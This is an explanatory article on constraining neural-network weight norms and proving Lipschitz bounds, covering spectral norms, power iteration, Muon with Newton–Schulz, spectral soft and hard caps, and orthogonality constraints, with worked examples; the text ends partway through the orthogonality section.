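# Norm-constrained training and enforced Lipschitz bounds in neural networks

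## What does it mean to constrain a network's weights, and what is a Lipschitz bound?

Norm-constrained training methods limit the size or shape of a neural network's weights, the numbers that the network learns. A norm measures the size of a vector or a matrix. In ordinary training, the weights start out random and their norms can then grow or shrink freely, whereas a norm constraint keeps the norms at or below a chosen value from the first step to the last. These constraints can also help prove a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. Researchers began using such constraints in the 2010s, mainly for networks that recognize or generate images. In 2025 and 2026, several groups applied them to language models, where the size of the benefit is still disputed.

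### Layers, loss and optimizer

A neural network sends a list of numbers, or vector, through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W, a rectangular table of learned numbers, and adds a second learned vector, the bias. It then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without the nonlinear functions, the stack would reduce to one matrix and one bias.

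For *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, Lee (2026) trained small networks to add two whole numbers below 113 and give the remainder after division by 113. The input has a block of 113 entries for each number, 226 in all, with a single 1 in each block marking the number's value. Each network has five weight matrices: one of size 256 × 226, three of 256 × 256 and a last one of 113 × 256, for a total of about 283,000 weights. The output is 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

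Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network is on its training examples. Lee's loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice, which is the average of −log P, where P is the probability the network gives to the right answer. It falls toward zero as P approaches 1. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer is a rule that uses gradients to update the weights. The simplest one subtracts the gradient times a small number, the learning rate η, from the weights. AdamW, the standard choice for large language models, divides a running mean of each weight's gradient by the typical size of that gradient, so each weight has its own step size.

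AdamW also includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at every step. In Lee's runs the factor is 1 − ηλ, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so the weights lose a thousandth of their size per step and would halve in about 700 steps without gradient updates. The gradient updates counteract this shrinkage, and the weights end up at whatever size balances the two. Weight decay thus influences the size of a matrix without fixing it in advance. A norm constraint instead defines a permitted set of matrices, and whenever a step takes the matrix off that set, the training program puts it back. This operation is called retraction.

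### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers are more complicated than Lee's. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one in a large table called the embedding. Each position in the text then has its own vector, and each layer adds to it. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the new vector as the sum of the old vector and contributions from an attention block and an MLP block. Adding a block's output to its input, x + block(x), is called a residual connection.

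Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices produce a query, a key and a value vector at each position. The block takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the results into positive weights that sum to 1 (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted average of the values. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Most designs also have normalization layers, which bring a vector to a standard size before a block uses it, for instance by subtracting the mean of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax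 turns these into probabilities for the next token.

### Measuring the size of a matrix

The natural measure of a vector's size is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A matrix has several useful measures of size, and a small example shows how they differ. The matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) stretches an input by a factor that depends on the input's direction. It sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 5), making both 5 times as long. But it sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), which is √45 ≈ 6.71 times as long, and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which is only √5 ≈ 2.24 times as long.

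These two factors are the singular values of the matrix, the amounts by which it stretches inputs along its principal directions. The matrix turns a circle of inputs into an ellipse, and the singular values are the stretches along the ellipse's long and short axes. In general, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues of the matrix's transpose times the matrix itself. Here that product has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25), and its eigenvalues are 45 and 5.

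The spectral norm is the largest singular value, 6.71 in the example, and so the most the matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50 ≈ 7.07. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here 45 + 5. The Frobenius norm is therefore at least the spectral norm and at most √r times the spectral norm, where r is the number of singular values. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), among other places, states this inequality. The two norms are close for a 2 × 2 matrix, but they can differ by a factor of almost 32 for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, so knowing one gives only a rough idea of the other at that size.

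Vector lengths are hard to compare across layers of different widths, because the length of a vector with many entries can be large even if each entry is small. The RMS norm corrects for this by dividing a vector's length by the square root of its number of entries, which gives the typical size of an entry. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines the RMS-to-RMS norm of a matrix as the largest factor by which the matrix can increase a vector's RMS norm. It equals the spectral norm times √(input width / output width), so a matrix that takes 1,024 numbers to 4,096 and has spectral norm 2 has an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1. Holding this norm at a similar value in every layer keeps typical entries from growing just because the network is wider.

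### The Lipschitz constant

A function f has the Lipschitz bound K if, for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂,

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector (other norms are possible). With K = 2, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by 0.2 at most, wherever the input happens to lie. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, keep the two terms apart, and with good reason. A function has at most one Lipschitz constant, but any number above that constant is a valid bound, however uninformative.

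The Lipschitz constant of a layer's linear part is the spectral norm of its weight matrix W. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, leaving W(x₁ − x₂), whose length is at most the spectral norm of W times the length of x₁ − x₂. The example matrix therefore has Lipschitz constant 6.71. The ReLU has constant 1. The GELU, a smoother function common in transformers, has a constant of about 1.13, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026). Some functions have no Lipschitz constant. The slope of x² grows without limit, so no single K works for every input, although K = 6 works for x between −3 and 3. The review notes that standard dot-product attention also has no Lipschitz constant, because its sensitivity grows with the size of its input.

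Two rules give a Lipschitz bound for a whole network from the bounds of its parts. When one function is applied after another, their bounds multiply. If the first changes its output by at most K₁ times the change in its input, and the second by at most K₂ times the change in its own input, the combined function has the bound K₁K₂. When the outputs of two functions are added, their bounds add, since in the worst case both outputs change in the same direction. For example, a residual connection adds a block's unchanged input to its output. Passing the input through unchanged has bound 1, so if the block has bound K, the sum has bound 1 + K.

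These rules can produce enormous bounds for deep networks. If every block has K = 1, each residual connection doubles the bound, so a 48-layer transformer, which has 96 blocks, has a bound of 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸. The network's actual sensitivity to its input can also grow this way. Newhouse and colleagues give the example of a block that copies its input, so that x + x = 2x at every layer.

More often, the multiplication rule gives a bound larger than the true Lipschitz constant. Suppose the first layer multiplies the first entry of its input by 10 and the second by 0.1. After a ReLU, the second layer multiplies the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the rule gives a bound of 100. But the second layer shrinks the direction that the first one stretched. Together they return any positive input unchanged, and the true Lipschitz constant is 1.

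The product is exact only if the direction that each layer stretches most lines up, after the nonlinear function, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in trained networks. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, measured the gap on networks with only two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, small enough to search a grid of inputs for the steepest slope. With four layers, the product of the spectral norms was 33 and the steepest slope was about 6.6. With ten layers, the product was 19,248 and the steepest slope was 17. The product of the Frobenius norms at ten layers was 7.3 million. Their refined method lowered the ten-layer bound to 2,463, still more than a hundred times too high. They also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two layers, so a quick exact method for large networks is very unlikely.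 The product of spectral norms is still widely used because it is quick to compute. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls it arguably the most popular bound for large networks, but warns that it can be much too pessimistic.

### The constraint sets

A norm constraint restricts a weight matrix to a set of permitted matrices. Five sets are common in the literature, and they differ mostly in how much freedom they leave the matrix. The table shows the result of applying each constraint to the example matrix, whose singular values were originally 6.71 and 2.24, and the number of equations the constraint imposes on a matrix with a million entries.

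| Constraint set | Rule in this example | Equations for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix | Singular values of the example afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius sphere | Frobenius norm is √2 | 1 | 1.34 and 0.45 |
| Row sphere | every row has length 1 | 1,000 | 1.27 and 0.61 |
| Spectral sphere | spectral norm is 3 | 1 | 3 and 1 (after rescaling the whole matrix) |
| Spectral ball | spectral norm is at most 3 | 0 (an inequality) | 3 and 2.24 (after cutting off only the excess) |
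| Stiefel manifold | rows have length 1 and are perpendicular | 500,500 | 1 and 1 |

Constraining a matrix to a Frobenius sphere fixes its total size but not how that size is divided among its singular values. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the sphere's radius in proportion to the square root of the output width. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a proportionality factor of 1, the radius is about 31.6, so the spectral norm can be anywhere from 1 (all directions stretched equally) to 31.6 (only one direction stretched).

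The row sphere, also called the oblique manifold, fixes the length of every row, so no single output can acquire much larger weights than the others. (A version for columns also exists.) It doesn't constrain the angles between rows, so the spectral norm can still vary. For a thousand rows of length 1, the spectral norm is again 31.6 if they all point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

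On the spectral sphere, the largest singular value is fixed and the others can take any value from zero up to it. In the spectral ball, the largest can also be smaller than this fixed value, so the constraint affects a matrix only when it reaches the edge of the ball.

The Stiefel manifold is by far the strictest of the five. Every matrix on it has singular values all equal to 1, so a square matrix can rotate or reflect its input but cannot stretch or shrink it in any direction. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* that a matrix with m rows must satisfy m(m + 1)/2 equations, so a square matrix loses about half of its degrees of freedom.

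### Limiting a matrix and bounding a network

People impose these constraints for two different purposes, one of which is to improve training. An and colleagues constrain the weight matrices of language models with up to 1.2 billion parameters, and they judge the results by the loss on held-out text, the stability of training, and how well the model tolerates coarse rounding of its weights. Their theorem is about whether the optimizer converges. They do not prove a Lipschitz bound for the network, and their purpose does not require one.

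Others want a proven limit on how much the whole network's output can change when its input changes. This requires a bound for every part of the network, including the parts without a weight matrix. Standard attention has no bound that holds for all inputs. A normalization layer divides by the spread of its input, so it can magnify tiny differences when that spread is close to zero. Newhouse and colleagues therefore altered the attention blocks and removed the normalization layers, in addition to limiting the weights.

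A constraint may not limit the size of the matrix that the network uses. Hu and colleagues keep the direction of every row on a sphere but give each row a learned multiplier, so the resulting matrix can still grow.

Anyone can compute a Lipschitz bound for a network trained without a norm constraint by multiplying the spectral norms of its layers. Scaman and Virmaux did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and got 36 million. A norm constraint lets people choose the bound before training and hold the network to it throughout.

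### The claimed benefits

Advocates of constrained weights claim that they make training more stable, networks more robust, and the effect of training settings easier to predict.

One reason to constrain weights is to keep training stable. Large training runs sometimes fail because numbers inside the network grow until the loss jumps or becomes undefined. Xie and colleagues argue that Muon, an optimizer whose updates have a known spectral norm, deals with only half of the problem, since the weights can still drift over many updates. They say that fixing the spectral norm of the weights too keeps the vectors that pass between layers within a steady range. One can test this claim about training without proving anything about the whole network.

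A change to an image too small for a person to notice can make a classifier name the wrong object. A Lipschitz bound could prove that a prediction is robust to changes up to a given size by showing that they cannot move the scores far enough to alter which one is highest. Such a proof is called a certificate. It needs a bound for the whole network, and that bound must be small compared with the gaps between the scores. A small K alone is not enough, because dividing all the scores by 100 also divides K by 100 without changing any prediction.

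Fixing the norm of a weight matrix makes the relative size of each update predictable. An update of norm 0.01 changes a matrix of norm 1 by one percent, but a matrix of norm 10 by only a tenth of a percent. If the weights grow during training, the same learning rate can therefore have quite different effects early and late. *Modular Manifolds*, a research post from the AI company Thinking Machines, adds a bound on how sensitive a layer's output is to its weights. If the layer's input has length 1, changing the weight matrix W by ΔW moves the output by at most the spectral norm of ΔW, so an optimizer that controls that norm also limits how much each step can disturb the layer. The post presents these arguments as a case for further research, and its experiment was limited to a small network that trained on the CIFAR-10 image collection in less than a minute.

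## How is a weight matrix's spectral norm measured and limited during training?

A singular value decomposition finds every singular value of a matrix W by writing it as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are the principal input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. The decomposition is too slow to repeat for every weight matrix at every training step. Newhouse and colleagues note that it uses a GPU's matrix-multiplication hardware poorly and usually needs full-precision arithmetic. Most training programs therefore rely on two faster tools, power iteration, which estimates only the largest singular value, and the matrix sign, which sets all the nonzero singular values to 1 without computing any of them.

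### Power iteration

Power iteration multiplies a vector by W and its transpose Wᵀ in turn. Each multiplication stretches the part of the vector that lies along the top principal direction more than it stretches the rest, so the vector gradually turns toward that direction. Its stretch then approaches the spectral norm. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), starting from (1, 0), the steps are:

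1. Multiply by W to get (3, 4). Its length, 5, is the first estimate. Divide by 5 to get (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.
2. Multiply by Wᵀ, which has rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), to get (5, 4). Its length is 6.40. Divide by it to get (0.78, 0.62).
3. Multiply by W again to get (2.34, 6.25), whose length is 6.67.

The next two estimates are 6.704 and 6.7078, and the true value is √45 ≈ 6.7082. Convergence is quick because each multiplication scales the relative size of the unwanted part of the vector by the ratio of the second singular value to the largest, which is 1/3 here. If the ratio were 0.99, halving the unwanted part would take 69 multiplications. The estimate converges to the true value unless the starting vector has no component along the top direction. With a starting vector of (1, −1), the estimate would stay at 2.24, but a random start avoids this in practice.

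Each estimate is the factor by which the matrix (or its transpose, which has the same singular values) stretches one vector. The spectral norm is the largest such factor for any vector, so the estimates approach it from below. Dividing a matrix by its estimated norm therefore gives a matrix whose true norm is slightly above 1. Dividing the example matrix by the estimate of 6.40 gives a norm of 1.048. These errors multiply in a Lipschitz bound, so for 48 layers with norm 1.05, the product of the norms is about 10.

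Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that one round of power iteration per training step, with one multiplication by Wᵀ and one by W, was enough. They worked on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Each round started from the vector produced at the previous step. One update changes a weight matrix only a little, so that vector is already close to the new top direction, and accuracy builds up over successive steps. In a discriminator with seven convolutional layers, the true norms mostly stayed within 0.05 of the target of 1, although the two largest layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training before they settled. Xie and colleagues store the vectors in the same way for language models and run a few iterations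 per step in 16-bit arithmetic.

### The norm of a convolution

A convolutional layer slides a small block of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes an output at each position from the patch of pixels underneath. Miyato and colleagues flattened the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and applied power iteration to that matrix. The flattened matrix acts on a single patch. But patches overlap, so each pixel affects outputs at several positions, and the convolution can stretch a whole image more than the flattened matrix can stretch any patch.

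A 3 × 3 kernel of ones, with one input and one output channel, flattens to a row of nine ones, which has spectral norm 3. But on a large uniform image, every output away from the edges is nine times the pixel value, so the convolution's norm is close to 9. Dividing the kernel by 3 reduces the flattened norm to 1, but the convolution can still nearly triple the Euclidean norm of its input.

Miyato and colleagues say in a footnote that a convolution's true norm depends on its padding and stride (how far the kernel moves between positions), but that it differs from the flattened kernel's norm only by a predefined factor. That factor actually varies with the kernel, but it is at most the square root of the number of patches that can contain one pixel. In their seven-layer discriminator, this limit is 3 for each of the four 3 × 3 layers with stride 1, and 2 for each of the three 4 × 4 layers with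 stride 2. Normalizing the flattened kernels therefore only guarantees a Lipschitz bound of 3⁴ × 2³ = 648 for that network, instead of 1, even if the norms are estimated perfectly.

Power iteration can also measure the spectral norm of the convolution itself. It only needs to multiply vectors by W and Wᵀ, and deep learning software can apply a convolution and its transpose without writing out the full matrix. Each round takes more computation because the vector is now a whole image.

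### The matrix sign and Muon

The matrix sign of W = UΣVᵀ, written msign(W), is UVᵀ, leaving out any singular directions whose singular value is zero. For the example matrix, msign(W) has rows (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89), which is a rotation by about 27 degrees with no stretching.

The usual way to compute it is Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplication and addition. The product XXᵀX has the same singular vectors as X, and its singular values are those of X cubed. Similarly, (XXᵀ)²X has the fifth powers. Any polynomial with only odd powers, such as ax + bx³ + cx⁵, can therefore act on all the singular values at once:

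X → aX + bXXᵀX + c(XXᵀ)²X.

The polynomials are chosen to move every singular value toward 1, and the classical choice is 1.5x − 0.5x³. The program first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, which brings all singular values into the range from 0 to 1. In the example they become 0.95 and 0.32. Applying the polynomial five times raises the smaller value to 0.46, 0.64, 0.83, 0.96 and finally 0.997. The larger value is within half a percent of 1 after the first application.

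Very small singular values take longer to get near 1 because the classical polynomial multiplies them by at most 1.5 at each step. A value of 0.001 would need about 17 steps. Chen and Chow (2014), working on electronic structure calculations, made the polynomial steeper near zero and roughly halved the number of iterations. According to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, a research post on speeding up the method, the developers of Muon found five degree-5 polynomials that give a decent approximation when each is applied once.

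Muon uses the matrix sign to build its updates. It keeps a running sum of gradients, the momentum M, and changes the weights by

W → W − η · msign(M),

where η is the learning rate. All the nonzero singular values of the update equal η, so its spectral norm is η however large or small the gradient was. Xie and colleagues explain the choice as steepest descent: if the loss changed in proportion to the update, no other update with spectral norm η or less would lower it further. Muon usually needs fewer steps than AdamW to reach a given loss, and developers have used it for large language models such as Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-5.

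The update's spectral norm stays within η only if the approximation to the matrix sign has no singular values above 1. Steep polynomials can overshoot this limit, so Newhouse and colleagues used a set of polynomials that never exceeds 1.

### A ceiling from weight decay

Once the size of each update is known, ordinary weight decay limits the size of the weights. With decay strength λ, each step shrinks the weights by a factor of 1 − ηλ and then adds an update of norm η at most. The norm of a sum is never more than the sum of the norms, so

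‖new W‖ ≤ (1 − ηλ)‖W‖ + η,

where the double bars here stand for the spectral norm. If ‖W‖ is at most 1/λ, the right-hand side is at most 1/λ − η + η = 1/λ. The norm can never cross that value. If the weights start above it, the excess shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − ηλ at every step. The learning rate cancels out, so the ceiling stays in place even when the learning rate changes during training. Newhouse and colleagues credit this observation to Pethick and colleagues (2025).

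The weights reach the ceiling only if the updates keep pushing in the same direction, so their actual norm is often lower. The ceiling can also be too high to be of much use. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, it is 10. Many training programs multiply Muon's updates by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, which raises the ceiling by the same factor. *Gram Newton-Schulz* uses a popular rule that multiplies the update by 0.2 times the square root of the larger dimension. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that factor is 12.8, which raises the ceiling to 128.

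AdamW gives no comparable ceiling, because it controls the size of each entry in an update, not the update's spectral norm. Suppose every entry of a 1,000 × 1,000 update is η or −η. Its spectral norm is about 32η if the signs make it stretch all directions about equally, but 1,000η if all the signs agree. With the larger value, the same argument would give a ceiling of 1,000/λ, far above any norm that matters in practice. Newhouse and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee for AdamW.

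### Seven ways to limit the singular values

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven methods that change the weights after each update. The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 1.10, 1.05 and 0.30. The intended limit is 1, and the matrix has just exceeded it after a Muon update with learning rate 0.1.

| Method | Effect on the singular values | Result | Keeps the norm at or below 1 with Muon? |
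|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay (λ = 1) | all shrink by 10 percent | 0.99, 0.95, 0.27 | yes |
| Spectral weight decay (strength 0.1) | the largest shrinks by 10 percent | 0.99, 1.05, 0.30 | no |
| Spectral normalization | all are divided by the largest | 1.00, 0.95, 0.27 | yes, up to the error of the estimate |
| Projection to all ones | all become 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | yes, up to the error of the matrix sign |
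| Spectral hammer | the largest becomes 1 | 1.00, 1.05, 0.30 | no |
| Spectral soft cap | large ones shrink, small ones barely change | 1.00, 0.97, 0.30 | yes |
| Spectral hard cap | those above 1 become 1 | 1.00, 1.00, 0.30 | yes, up to the error of the matrix sign |

Weight decay keeps the spectral norm within its limit by shrinking every singular value at every step, including those far below the limit. Spectral normalization also scales down the whole matrix because of one large singular value, but it preserves the ratios between singular values. Setting every singular value to one discards those ratios. Miyato and colleagues objected to this in discriminators because it gives directions that training would otherwise eliminate the same weight as useful ones.

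To apply spectral normalization, Miyato and colleagues let the optimizer update an unconstrained matrix W, used W divided by its estimated spectral norm in the network, and computed the gradient through that division. Newhouse and colleagues instead applied it by overwriting the weights after each step.

Spectral weight decay and the spectral hammer both correct only one direction per step. The matrix in the table still has norm 1.05 afterwards because its second singular value was also too large. Correcting one direction per step works poorly with Muon, whose updates can increase many singular values at once. The hammer works better with AdamW, whose updates tend to concentrate on a few directions, but it still doesn't guarantee that the norm stays within the limit.

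### The soft cap and the hard cap

Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral soft cap for Muon. It applies two odd polynomials in turn to the weight matrix,

p₁(x) = x − αx³ and then p₂(x) = x + αx³,

where α ≥ 0 sets the strength. If one multiplies out p₂(p₁(x)), the x³ terms cancel and leave

x − 3α²x⁵ + 3α³x⁷ − α⁴x⁹.

The soft cap changes a singular value x by an amount roughly proportional to x⁵ when x is small, so small singular values hardly change.

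The strength α has to be just large enough to undo the largest increase one step can cause. Suppose the cap is 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no weight decay. A singular value that starts at 1 can then rise to at most 1.1. Setting the expression above equal to 1 at x = 1.1 gives a degree-4 equation in α, whose smallest positive solution is about 0.159. With this α, the first polynomial lowers 1.1 to 0.889, and the second raises it to 1.000. A singular value of 0.5 falls only to 0.498.

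Newhouse and colleagues prove that a suitable α always exists and that weights that start within the cap stay within it. The proof uses the known size of Muon's update rather than a measurement of the spectral norm, so it doesn't apply to AdamW. Weight decay lowers the largest possible spectral norm after a step to σ(1 − ηλ) + η, where σ is the cap, so the required α is smaller. When σ = 1/λ, α is zero and the soft cap reduces to plain weight decay.

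The program must recompute α, the strength of the cap, whenever the learning rate changes. At a learning rate of 0.01, an α of 0.06 is enough. If α stayed at 0.16, the largest singular value would fall to about 0.67 or lower, because the cap would remove more at each step than the updates could restore. Even with the right α, the norm can drift slightly below the cap late in training, because the calculation assumes that every update increases the norm as much as possible.

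The spectral hard cap aims to leave every singular value below the cap exactly as it is. It starts from the identity

min(x, β) = ½(β + x − |β − x|),

where β is the cap. For β = 1, this gives ½(1 + 1.1 − 0.1) = 1 when x = 1.1, and ½(1 + 0.3 − 0.7) = 0.3 when x = 0.3. The absolute value of a number is the number times its sign, so the matrix sign can carry out the same calculation on all the singular values together:

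½[β · msign(W) + W − msign(βI − msign(W)Wᵀ)(β · msign(W) − W)],

where I is the identity matrix. This takes two matrix signs, each of which needs about 15 matrix multiplications with five iterations of the standard routine. The soft cap needs only four multiplications in total. The hard cap's approximation errors also do not shrink with the learning rate, so they can build up near the end of training, when the updates are tiny.

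A gentler variant applies weight decay only to the part of each singular value above β. If it removes a fraction λ of this excess after each update, the spectral norm has an upper bound of β + η(1 − λ)/λ, where η is the learning rate. With β = 1, λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the bound is 1.1, and it approaches 1 as the learning rate falls to zero.

### Which methods held the limit

Newhouse and colleagues tested the methods with Muon on a three-layer network of width 256, trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. They limited the RMS-to-RMS norm, which is the spectral norm adjusted for the matrix's shape. Spectral normalization and projection to all ones held the hidden matrix's norm at the target, while weight decay, the soft cap and the hard cap kept it below the target. The hammer exceeded the target, although the norm was starting to fall by the end of training. Spectral weight decay sets no limit in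 advance, so it had no target to test.

Spectral normalization and the two caps also came within one percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with ordinary weight decay, while the other methods came within four. These three are therefore the best supported choices when the limit must hold throughout training, and Newhouse and colleagues used them for their language models. The evidence for ranking the three is thin because it comes mainly from one small image network.

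In a sweep of 1,600 small CIFAR-10 networks, those trained with Muon reached both lower loss and lower Lipschitz bounds than those trained with AdamW. With AdamW, only the hammer gave a competitive balance between loss and Lipschitz bound.

Even the strict methods are exact only in theory. Power iteration underestimates the norm, Newton–Schulz is an approximation, and 16-bit arithmetic adds rounding errors. Any proof about a finished network should therefore use norms recomputed from its final weights at high precision, which is practical because it is done only once.

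### What the methods cost

Power iteration takes far less computation than Newton–Schulz iteration. For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix, one round of power iteration takes about 17 million arithmetic operations, while five standard Newton–Schulz iterations take about 97 billion. Miyato and colleagues found that spectral normalization added almost nothing to the training time on 48 × 48 images from the STL-10 dataset.

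Xie and colleagues timed whole training steps for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, using 4 million tokens per step on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. AdamW took 6,734 milliseconds per step and Muon took 6,879. MuonSphere, which also rescales each hidden weight matrix to a fixed spectral norm before the Muon update, took 6,950. Measuring and fixing the norms added only about 1 percent to Muon's step time.

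The full Spectral Sphere optimizer took 7,666 milliseconds, 11 percent more than Muon. It searches for the best update that, to a first approximation, leaves the largest singular value unchanged. The search tries candidates one at a time and computes a matrix sign for each. The first, unoptimized version took 10,929 milliseconds. Much of the reduction came from spreading the work more evenly across GPUs and using lower precision where it was safe.

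Muon's overhead depends heavily on the training setup. *Gram Newton-Schulz* reports that computing the matrix sign takes between 2 and 17 percent of total training time. The share is higher with small batches because each update requires the same amount of computation regardless of how many tokens are in the batch.

Newer methods compute the matrix sign either more accurately or faster. Polar Express (2025) changes the sequence of polynomials to get a more accurate result from the same number of iterations, but it doesn't make each iteration faster. The extra accuracy seems to matter little for Muon's updates. Xie and colleagues, who used Polar Express with eight iterations, also tried five iterations and other polynomials, and the training loss changed by less than 0.001. Accuracy matters more in methods such as the hard cap, where errors in the matrix sign carry over directly into the weights.

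*Gram Newton-Schulz* computes the matrix sign faster. The standard routine multiplies the full rectangular matrix X twice per iteration. The new one computes the smaller square matrix XXᵀ, runs most of the iterations on it, and multiplies by X again at the end. Because XXᵀ is symmetric, the GPU needs to compute only half of its entries. The first version was unstable in 16-bit arithmetic, and a test run with a 430-million-parameter model produced loss spikes and then infinite values. Recomputing the square matrix from X after two iterations fixed this. The final version cut the time for the matrix sign by 40 to 50 percent, and the models' perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on held-out text stayed within 0.01 of the standard method's.

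## How are weight matrices kept orthogonal during training?

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, where m is at most n, has orthonormal rows when WWᵀ = I, the identity matrix. All its singular values then equal 1. If a matrix has more rows than columns, the same condition applies to its columns. The set of matrices that meet this condition is called the Stiefel manifold. The simplest way to keep the weights on it is to project them after every update by replacing them with their matrix sign, which sets every singular value to 1. But the optimizer computes each update without accounting for the constraint, so the projection can cancel or redirect much of it. Other methods build the constraint into the loss, the formula for the weights, or the update itself.

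Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows of W. For a matrix with m rows, the constraint WWᵀ = I therefore sets m row lengths to 1 and makes m(m − 1)/2 pairs of rows perpendicular, for a total of m(m + 1)/2 equations. A 2 × 2 matrix has four entries and must satisfy three equations, which leaves one free number, the angle of a rotation. Large square matrices lose about half of their degrees of freedom, but a 1,000 × 4,000 matrix loses only about an eighth.

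The main reason to accept this loss is to keep signals and gradients at a steady size. The network multiplies signals by W on the way forward and gradients by Wᵀ on the way back. If each of 50 layers stretched a vector by a factor of 1.1, its length would grow 117-fold, and with a factor of 0.9 it would shrink to about half a percent of its original length. A square orthogonal matrix preserves every length in both directions. A wide matrix with orthonormal rows preserves the lengths of gradients, but on the way forward it discards any part of the input that is perpendicular to all its rows. Perpendicular rows also keep a layer's outputs from duplicating one another. Some image classifiers with certified robustness use orthogonal layers because each has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

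### Penalties and reparameterizations

A soft penalty adds β‖WWᵀ − I‖² to the loss, where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm and β sets the penalty's strength. Each singular value σ contributes β(σ² − 1)², which is zero only at σ = 1. The penalty works with any optimizer but keeps W only approximately orthogonal. If the rest of the loss falls at rate g as a singular value increases, that value settles near 1 + g/(8β), where the penalty rises at the same rate. A larger β reduces this error but makes the loss steeper near σ = 1, so training needs a smaller learning rate.

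Approximate orthogonality can be an advantage. Hu and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Vorontsov and colleagues in which soft constraints did better than exact ones in recurrent networks. These networks are especially prone to growing or shrinking signals because they apply the same weight matrix at every time step.

A reparameterization trains a different matrix and computes W from it with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. The usual starting point is a skew-symmetric matrix B, one with Bᵀ = −B. Its matrix exponential,

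exp(B) = I + B + B²/2 + B³/6 + …,

is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−B), is also its inverse. The Cayley transform, (I − B)⁻¹(I + B), is orthogonal too, and it needs one matrix inverse instead of an infinite series. An n × n skew-symmetric matrix has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, exactly as many as the constraint leaves to a square W.

If B has rows (0, −b) and (b, 0), the exponential of B is a rotation by b radians and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2 arctan(b). Neither can produce a reflection, and the Cayley transform also cannot produce a half-turn, which would need an infinite b.

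The optimizer can change the entries of B freely, but every training step has to compute the formula and the gradient through it. Approximating the formula can leave the matrix not exactly orthogonal. PSOFT, a 2026 method for fine-tuning language models, replaces the inverse in the Cayley transform with a five-term series. Hu and colleagues found that the singular values of the resulting matrix ranged from 0.86 to 1.00, whereas those of an orthogonal matrix all equal 1.

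### Moving along the manifold

Riemannian optimization trains W itself and moves it along the manifold. Adding a change Δ to W gives

(W + Δ)(W + Δ)ᵀ = I + (ΔWᵀ + WΔᵀ) + ΔΔᵀ.

The last term is negligible when Δ is small, so W + Δ stays orthogonal to first order if ΔWᵀ + WΔᵀ = 0. The matrices Δ that satisfy this equation form the tangent space at W, a flat approximation to the curved manifold. Each training step then has three parts:

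1. Project the gradient G onto the tangent space by computing G − sym(GWᵀ)W, where sym(X) = (X + Xᵀ)/2. This is the tangent matrix closest to G.
2. Subtract the learning rate η times the projected gradient from W.
3. Apply a retraction to return the result to the manifold.

Suppose W is the 2 × 2 identity matrix and G has rows (1, 2) and (4, 3). Then sym(GWᵀ) has rows (1, 3) and (3, 3), and subtracting sym(GWᵀ)W from G gives a projected gradient with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). With η = 0.1, the step gives a matrix with rows (1, 0.1) and (−0.1, 1). The rows are still perpendicular, but each has length √1.01, or about 1.005. Dividing them by that length gives a clockwise rotation by 5.71 degrees.

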